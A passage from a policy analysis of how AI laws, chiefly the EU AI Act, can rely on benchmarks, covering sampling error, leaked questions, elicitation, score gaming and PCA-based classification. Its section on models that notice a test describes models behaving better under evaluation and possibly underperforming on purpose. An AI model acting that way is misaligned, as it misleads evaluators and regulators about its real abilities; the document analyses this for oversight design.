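The 200 questions are a sample of the questions that the authors could have asked. For a model that would answer half of all such questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. The model could score 43% on one set of 200 and 57% on an equally good set. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 questions. Real tests can have fewer than 200 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes 172 of the 279 questions in its virology test because they require images, which leaves 107 questions and a margin of more than 9 points.

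Suppose that 20 of the 200 questions leaked and that a model has memorised the answers. Its true score, the share it would get right without any leak, is 45%. On average, it would answer 81 of the 180 clean questions correctly, plus all 20 leaked ones, for a total of 101 out of 200, or 50.5%. At that score, the law covers a model that legislators meant to leave out. Actual results vary by chance, and a model with a true score of 45% has about a 9% chance of reaching the threshold on a clean test and about a 59% chance with the leak.

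Faulty questions can have the opposite effect. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 200 questions, a model with a true score of 55% gets 99 of the 180 sound questions right and is marked wrong on the other 20. It scores 49.5%, so the duties don't apply to it. The two problems can also offset each other and go unnoticed. With 20 leaked questions and 20 faulty ones, a model with a true score of 45% scores 46%, which looks accurate.

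A drafter can deal with sampling error by replacing the single cutoff score with a range. The law would impose no extra duties for a model scoring below 43% and would impose them for one scoring above 57%, and the agency would order further tests for anything in between. A range helps less with leaked questions and faulty scoring, because they shift scores in one direction by an amount unknown until someone audits the questions.

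### Whether the score tracks the harm

A test is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Benchmark makers often don't show that their tests are valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or on no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that ability.

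In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether well-known benchmarks include questions about the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Major developers report results on five of these, including MMLU, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The Code lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and propensities, or tendencies, such as making things up. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with whichever of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tested.

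To check the model's labels, human experts labelled 597 of the questions. Their agreement with the model was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Code doesn't link capabilities and propensities to its four main risks, so the researchers then decided by hand which ones contribute to each risk.

| Risk in the Code | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
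|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The last column is more useful to a legislator than the percentages. Manipulation looks well covered only because the researchers counted every question on made-up facts or social bias as a question on manipulation. A wrong answer to a history question does not show that a model can manipulate people. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control were included because their labels connect them with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

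The percentages also depend on how the researchers built their collection. MMLU accounts for 115,700 of the questions, which matches its full download, but developers report results on a test of only about 14,000. The rest is mostly practice material. The researchers also left out coding benchmarks and specialised biosecurity tests that some developers use, so the study doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations of such risks. The zeros are still a serious problem for a law that relies on popular public benchmarks, because a provider could file its results on all six and tell the AI Office nothing about whether its model can evade human oversight.

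### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

The case against benchmarks is harder to make for specialised biology benchmarks, because they are much closer to the harm than MMLU is. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those who could use models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

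In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carries over to a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the procedures, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced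 them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

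The trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People disagree about why high benchmark scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some of the laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

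In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) place more of the blame on the models. With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice about these choices, which require no manual skill. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

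The trial is therefore weak evidence that today's models are safe, but it is better evidence about benchmarks. In mid-2025, a model could beat most virologists on a written test without measurably increasing the number of novices who completed the work. A law that set its threshold at expert level on such a test would have covered models before anyone could show that they helped novices in a laboratory. That may be acceptable, or even desirable, if crossing the threshold only leads to closer testing, but it is much harder to defend if the developer is then barred from releasing the model.

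### How hard the tester tried

Evaluators call getting a model to show what it can do *elicitation*. A tester can give the model tools, let it try again after a failure, or allow it more computation while it works. Evaluators usually measure that computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If a model fails because it used up the tokens the tester allowed, its score understates what it can do.

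Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the size of this effect by running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token limits than testers normally use (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Scores kept rising on several benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, cybersecurity and expert knowledge, but extra tokens made little difference on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Newer models generally achieved more at the larger limits, so a limit that seemed generous last year may now understate a model's abilities by more.

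The number of tokens a model is allowed to use in a test can change whether a law applies to it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the institute's hacking tasks by how long each would take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. If a law covered any model with an 80% success rate on 8-hour hacking tasks, two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether the law applied because they had set different token limits.

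The format of the questions matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how test conditions affect measured safety. Based on its results for other properties, it predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge chemical, biological and cyber risks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits the method of elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

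A law that names a benchmark therefore has to deal with the token limit as well as the other test conditions. A fixed limit is easy to enforce but goes out of date, as the questions do. AISI is working on a more flexible rule, in which the tester keeps raising the limit until the model stops solving harder tasks. This can be expensive. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

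Developers could reasonably object that a very large limit exaggerates the danger from an ordinary criminal, who couldn't afford to reach it. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting scores across a range of limits. Scores at high limits are relevant to well-funded attackers, and scores at low limits to people with few resources. But to set a legal threshold, somebody still has to choose which of these attackers the legislature had in mind.

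### Gaming a score that has legal effect

Developers already have a commercial incentive to score highly, and Branford and Kraft report two cases in which it damaged trust. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's published Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, but the funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced o3's groundbreaking score on the benchmark. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems.

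A developer can also distort a score without cheating outright. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several ways a benchmark can influence development. For example, a team may use it to choose training data or to decide which saved version of a model to release. If the team repeatedly picks the version with the best score, the score may improve faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and calls for studies that compare the benchmark score with a separate measure of the same ability.

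A legal rule can change which score a developer wants. If a benchmark determines whether the law covers a model, as in the classification methods that the Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed, a developer that wants to avoid extra duties prefers a low score. It can get one by testing the model with few tokens and no tools, or by training it to fail that type of question. If the benchmark measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, the developer wants a high score. It can train the model to refuse the kinds of prompts in the test, even if the model still answers when the wording changes slightly.

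The same defect can therefore help a developer under one law and hurt it under another:

| Problem | Score on a test of dangerous capability (developer wants it low) | Score on a refusal test (developer wants it high) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Too high, so the law may cover a weaker model | Too high, because the model has learned those prompts |
| Hidden tests or answer keys that reject correct answers | Too low, so a capable model may escape | Too low, so a safe model may fail |
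| Little effort by the tester | Too low | Too high, because nobody tried hard to get around the refusals |
| Training aimed at the test | Too low | Too high |

On a capability test, a developer therefore has a reason to remove leaked questions from the training data, but no reason to put much effort into elicitation. On a refusal test, it has no reason to do either. An agency should have its auditors focus on the steps that the developer has an interest in skipping.

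A developer can lower a model's score on a capability test with or without reducing the capability itself. Removing dangerous virology from the training data may reduce both, as the legislature intended, whereas training the model to give wrong answers in the format of the test lowers only the score. A second test with different questions can help to distinguish the two cases.

Refusal tests have a similar validity problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. A high score on a fixed set of forbidden requests would not have shown how little the safeguards obstructed people who could rephrase their questions for hours. Pushing refusal scores up also harms legitimate users, because a model that refuses anything resembling a test prompt will refuse harmless questions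 from scientists.

### Models that notice a test

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Many test questions look different from ordinary requests. They may describe an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, or use a standard format that the model has seen in training. A model that behaves better when it detects these signs will look safer in the test than in use. If it has learned in training that high capability scores lead to restrictions, it might also deliberately underperform.

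A product that can detect a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the scenarios.

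A tester can make scenarios more realistic, compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, or look inside the model, as Anthropic did. Looking inside the model requires much deeper access than sending it questions. The problem of models recognising tests is most serious for tests of what a model tends to do. A model that recognises a virology exam still has to know virology to pass it, so a high score remains informative, but a low score or a perfect record of refusals is more doubtful.

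### Possible repairs and their costs

*Private test items* are the most direct answer to leaks. OpenAI recommends that experts write new tasks privately, without copying them from public sources. This also makes it harder for a developer to train for the exact test. But outsiders can't check private items for faults, whereas researchers could examine the SWE-bench tasks closely because they were public. Testing can also expose the items. If the tester doesn't run the model on its own computers, every question passes through the developer's, and the agency needs a contract that prevents the developer from keeping the questions. As FrontierMath shows, the party with the most at stake may still have access to a benchmark described as private.

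Esposito and Zhang favour keeping the questions secret but making the procedures public. The agency could also publish who has seen the questions, and let independent reviewers inspect them under a duty of confidentiality. This would address some of the concern about secret legal tests, though a company that fails by one question would still want to see that question.

*Rotating sets* replace some of the items at regular intervals. This limits the damage from a leak and postpones saturation if the new items are harder. However, scores from different editions may not be comparable. If this year's questions are 5 points harder than last year's, a model that would have scored 52% now scores 47%, and the law stops covering it although the model hasn't changed. Examination boards repeat some questions in each edition and use them to adjust the scores. An agency could do the same, but the repeated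 questions are the most likely to leak. It would also need to publish the adjustment method before anyone knew which models benefited.

*Public funding* addresses the shortage of good new tests. In the model Esposito and Zhang use, a private producer pays the full cost of a valid benchmark but captures only part of its value, because regulators, customers and rival developers also benefit from accurate scores. The producer therefore invests less than would be best for society. The cost also rises as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are still difficult. Esposito and Zhang propose sustained public or quasi-public investment, with independent governance and a protected pool of questions that experts keep renewing. Their case for underinvestment is theoretical, but the two coding audits are consistent with it, since companies and researchers relied on both benchmarks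 for months before anyone published a thorough check.

These tests cost little compared with developing a leading model. METR puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million, a widely used virology benchmark at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. METR sees skilled staff as the greater constraint, since the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. Public money alone would not solve that, because the agency would compete with AI companies for the same experts. Public funding would also make the test depend on annual budgets and give ministers a way to put pressure on it. Developers could pay through a common fund instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the novice trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

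*Several tests at once* make gaming harder and reduce the damage from a fault in any one of them. Prandi and colleagues recommend a "portfolio of evidence" in which regulators also use expert attack testing and monitoring of models in use. The difficulty is how to combine the results. If a law uses four clean, independent tests like the 200-question one, and crossing 50% on any of them triggers it, a model with a true score of 45% has about a 31% chance of being covered by chance, compared with 9% for one test. If a model has to cross the line on all four, one with a true score of 55% has about a 25% chance of not being covered, and its developer needs to game only one test to avoid the law.

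Adding more tests of the same kind also does not solve the validity problem. Four written virology exams all test the ability to answer questions rather than the ability to grow a virus. METR suggests that evaluators run fast benchmarks on every new model and, about twice a year, a slower trial with human participants to check whether the benchmark scores are still meaningful. At the price of the first trial, that would cost under $4 million a year for this one risk. Other trials, such as one on whether models help teams of experts create new weapons, would be harder to design.

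METR accepts that, under its plan, a dangerous model might be in use for some months before a trial reveals the danger. That delay can be tolerable when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can then strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. It isn't tolerable when the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download, because nobody can recall the copies. For those models, a legislature that wanted evidence from a human trial would have to require it before release, and the developer would have to wait months for the result.

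## Using benchmarks to decide which models a law covers

Despite their faults, benchmarks can help to select models for closer examination. Of the five texts compared earlier, only the EU AI Act uses them for this purpose, though it relies mainly on a count of computing operations.

### How a model enters the EU's class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The second is by a decision of the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

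The definition contains no number, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Providers can know this in advance because they reserve computing capacity well before they finish training, according to recital 112, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman. With its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm blog, the Commission's guidelines allow evidence about the model's capabilities, so poor benchmark results could already help a provider to get its model out of the class.

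Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used for training, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The criterion on benchmarks, point (e), also covers autonomy and access to tools, which can be decisive according to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission could designate a model with middling scores and a very large number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

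None of these provisions specifies a benchmark or a score. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still refers only to "indicators and benchmarks". Under Recital 111, the chosen tools should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk.

### One score from many benchmarks

The most detailed proposal for filling this gap comes from a group of experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, assembled in 2024. The Centre published six of the group's studies in October 2025 as external studies, each with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

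Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one measure of general capability. They want benchmarks that are public and widely accepted, test general abilities, and take less than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. They would drop a benchmark as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

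Their suggested set has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions; MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test longer software and machine-learning tasks. The set quickly became outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought HumanEval might be saturated, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified less than five months after the study appeared.

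To combine the scores, they use principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, this combination works as a measure of general capability. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score of all the models and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A model's result then shows how far it is above or below average.
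2. Use PCA to find a weight for each benchmark.
3. Multiply each standardised result by its weight and add them up.

The score is Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark *i*, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and standard deviation for that benchmark, and pᵢ is its weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. With results written as fractions, the score is 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

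The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers just capable enough to belong in the class. An illustrative example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Eight other models scored higher. A provider could put its own results into the formula and immediately see whether its model was above the threshold.

### How well one number fits

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the four sets of scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the variation between these models but loses almost a third of it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly reports that a single dimension gives a good approximation of results on 39 benchmarks.

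The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a rival approach to measuring AI capabilities, objects that the results of such analyses depend on which models and benchmarks they include. It also argues that describing models as having only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with calling their abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some tasks and weak in similar ones. This objection matters most for a specialised model, because the main component can describe the average model well and still be a poor guide to one that is much better at biology than at anything else.

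Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their ranking was by removing benchmarks. Without MMLU-Pro, the agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.91, where 1 means the same order. This implies that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models switched order. That suggests the ranking as a whole is fairly stable, but small changes in score near the threshold can still change which models a law covers. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and about four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have put it in the class.

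Some of the data were also poor, as the researchers acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, well above GPT-4o's 47.6%. The Llama score is hard to believe and may be one of the few missing results that the researchers estimated. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

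Even a perfect fit would show only that the benchmarks agree with one another, not that a high score predicts systemic risk, which is also a criterion in recital 111. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### A worked example

To make the calculation easier to follow, this example uses five of the study's models and three of its tests. The scores in the last column come from a new PCA on these fifteen results, so they differ from those in the study.

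| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | −1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.9% | 34.3% | 46.8% | −2.05 |

Llama scores 0.03 standard deviations above the mean on MMLU-Pro, 0.93 below it on GPQA-diamond and 0.79 below it on MATH-level-5. The PCA gives the three tests weights of 0.54, 0.61 and 0.58, so Llama's combined score is 0.54 × 0.03 − 0.61 × 0.93 − 0.58 × 0.79, or about −1.0. A negative score means only that the model is below this group's average. If the threshold is GPT-4o's score of −0.50, the class contains o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The first component accounts for 88% of the variation, but a high figure means little with only five models.

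A hypothetical model that specialises in science might match o3-mini's 66.2% on GPQA-diamond but get only 60% on MMLU-Pro and 40% on MATH-level-5. Its combined score would be −0.94, so it would stay outside the class even though it answers difficult science questions as well as the best model in the table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest testing in stages to save money, which would exclude this specialist even earlier. Under their illustrative cutoffs, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. DeepSeek-R1 would also have been excluded at this stage, because a technical fault in the test gave it a score of 49.9%. A regulator that tests in stages should therefore check any surprisingly low score before ending the tests.

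### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that general scores can understate a model's danger, because a model less capable than the leaders can still have dangerous tendencies or be easy to misuse. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger", which would classify models by both their general capability and their results on safety benchmarks. The safety benchmarks would test directly whether a model produces harmful output or helps with, for example, a cyberattack. Vanschoren also worked on the capability study, and this study has the same external status.

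To limit the cost, Vanschoren would test models in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo the cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations with users. A model would move to the second tier if it exceeded the capability threshold, showed a warning sign in the quick checks, or was meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis. The second tier would consist of more expensive tests for specific dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

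The first tier does not fully fit the argument for having two triggers. Vanschoren's own example of a hidden danger is a model with modest general scores that could help with a nuclear attack. Such a model would never reach the tests on weapons if it showed no sign of manipulation or loss of control and its provider did not plan to use it in a high-risk field. Adding a few dozen questions on biology, chemistry and hacking to the first tier would reduce this problem with little extra testing.

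Good safety benchmarks are also scarce. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but says that many cover only narrow topics and that many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, but thinks testing for manipulation and loss of control is still at an early stage. He therefore wants human experts to probe models as well, and public funding for better benchmarks.

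The Act's wording creates another difficulty. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and designation requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the leading models. A mediocre model that readily obeys dangerous requests does not clearly meet either condition. The Commission could add safety benchmarks to the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but it could not use that power to rewrite the definition in Article 3.

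### A line that moves with every release

Because the definition refers to "the most advanced" models, a model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities without changing. In the small example, if the regulator raises the threshold from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 after stronger models appear, GPT-4o falls outside the class.

Changing the reference model can greatly change how many models a law covers. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but wrote that by July OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. Their 33 models include neither of these, but they do include o1-preview, an early version of o1. Moving the threshold from GPT-4o to o1-preview reduces the number of covered models from nine to two. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and accept that some models would drop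 out each time.

There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold as models improve. Regulators and outside researchers know least about the newest models, while older ones have a record of use. Defences also improve, for instance when software companies fix weaknesses that an older model could find. If the threshold stayed fixed, the class would eventually include ordinary models from small companies, and the AI Office would have to spread its staff over all of them.

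Some dangers, however, do not depend on how a model compares with others. If a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it can still do so after a competitor releases a stronger one. The older model may become more dangerous as more people use it or learn to get around its safeguards. If its weights are public, people can keep using it for years after its provider's extra duties end.

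The computation threshold has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed while training runs grow, so more models cross it every year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations in the following months. Many of them will be well behind the most advanced models, so the presumption covers a growing number of models outside the small group that meets the definition it is supposed to approximate.

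The Act also does not explain clearly how a model leaves the class. Article 52 provides for reassessment of models that the Commission has designated. For a model that entered through the presumption, it mentions only the arguments that the provider submits with its notification, and the provider may submit these long before the model falls behind the most capable ones. To avoid this problem, a drafter could let a model enter the class by matching the most capable models, but leave only when its provider shows that it no longer poses a serious danger. Providers would object to having duties for old models, so the law could reduce those duties to incident reporting and security once a model had been in use for some time.

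Updating the threshold every six months would also be hard to reconcile with EU procedure. If the Commission made each change by delegated act, the three-month objection period would take up half the time before the next update. If that period were extended to six months, the new threshold could be out of date on the day it took effect.

### Computation, revenue and spending in the United States

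American legislators have avoided relative definitions. For most duties, Illinois, like California and New York, combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines the same computation threshold with two size classes. To count as "large", a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the top tier described earlier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

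Some invented developers show how differently these rules work:

| Developer | EU AI Act | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 4×10²⁴ operations that equals the best models | No presumption, but the capability test or designation could cover it | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2×10²⁶ operations; revenue of $10 million a year; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | Presumed to be in the class | Exempt from most duties | Below both size classes |
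| 2×10²⁶ operations; $100 million a year; $1.5 billion spent | Presumed to be in the class | Exempt from most duties | Large |
| 2×10²⁶ operations; $2 billion a year; $12 billion spent | Presumed to be in the class | Main duties apply | Very large |

The second developer has the resources to build a leading model but has sold very little, perhaps because investors pay for its research, and it is exempt from the main duties in both American texts. The bill combines a low revenue threshold with a spending test, so it would cover the third developer, which Illinois largely exempts. Revenue and spending are reasonable measures of who can afford an audit, but they are poor indicators of how dangerous a model is. A company with almost no revenue could still train a model that helps to make weapons.

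The bill lets the Under Secretary for AI Security raise the thresholds, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms usually let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which would be a reason to lower the computation threshold. The restriction protects small developers from an agency decision to cover them, but it also means that only Congress could respond if a dangerous model needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction.

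### Certainty against accuracy

The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a developer knows before training ends whether the law will apply, so it can hire evaluators, plan tests and talk to the regulator in time. A benchmark score is only available once there is a model to test, and it may change when the developer adds tools or allows more tokens. Two companies can also disagree about a score more easily than about the size of a training run, although operations are not always simple to count. In the EU, for example, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

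Despite this certainty, computation can be a poor guide to capability. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's telecoms regulator RTR estimates that Meta used about 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, almost four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek has reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In the 33-model table, however, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 0.52. With GPT-4o as the reference, the computation rule presumes that the weaker model belongs in the class and leaves out the stronger one.

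These two errors have different consequences. If a law wrongly includes Llama, Meta pays for some unnecessary tests and paperwork. If it wrongly leaves out DeepSeek-V3, a more capable model may reach the public without the required tests. It therefore makes sense to keep computation as the first test and use benchmarks mainly to add models that it misses. A provider below the computation threshold might have to run a cheap set of benchmarks once it had used, say, 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and a high score would lead to closer examination. A low score should count for less, because the provider benefits from it. A provider above the threshold that wants its model removed from the class could be asked to let the AI Office or an outside laboratory repeat the tests.

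Part of the burden of such a scheme would fall on companies that have no dangerous models. A smaller developer could reasonably complain that it learns whether the law covers its model only after spending its training budget. Publishing the benchmarks, the test settings and the threshold in advance would help, since the developer could test unfinished versions of the model and estimate whether the finished one would reach the threshold. Publication would also make the benchmarks easier to train for, so the regulator would need some private questions to check the results.

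As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act adding a benchmark to Article 51, and there is no sign of a confirmed designation based on one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February that made reviewing the computation threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that it had made no commitment.

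Enforcement began before the Commission settled the question. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from these requests that the office expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider can do this mostly by calculation. A provider with an efficient model below that threshold has to decide for itself which benchmarks to use, which models count as the most advanced, and how close to them its model must come to meet the criteria.

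## Relying on the state of the art and industry best practice

A provider that knows its model is in the systemic-risk class still has to work out which tests reflect the "state of the art" under Article 55 of the AI Act. Providers face the same question about "best practices" under the American texts. Courts have dealt with similar wording in older industries, and two of their decisions are useful for AI.

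### Three levels of strictness in German law

General clauses are common in German technical law. Legal writers have counted about forty versions, according to DVGW, the technical association of the German gas and water industry. The Federal Constitutional Court ranked the main ones by strictness in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, after a farm owner challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, then a new type of nuclear plant. Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I* reports that the Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and that the court had to decide whether parliament could leave the required precautions so open.

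The last column of this table applies each level to AI testing, as an illustration:

| Wording | What it requires | A test for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in practice | The written question sets that most developers already use |
| State of the art | The most advanced methods that work, even if few people use them yet | High token limits, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, trials with novices |
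| State of science and technology | Every precaution that current science considers necessary | Reliable proof that the model isn't hiding its abilities |

A judge can apply the first level by asking what most practitioners do, but the legal duty then lags behind the best methods. "State of the art" keeps the duty closer to those methods, but it draws officials and judges into disputes between experts. The court held that, at the strictest level, an authority must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can yet carry it out. A law that used this wording for AI would come close to banning any model if nobody can reliably measure its ability to evade human oversight.

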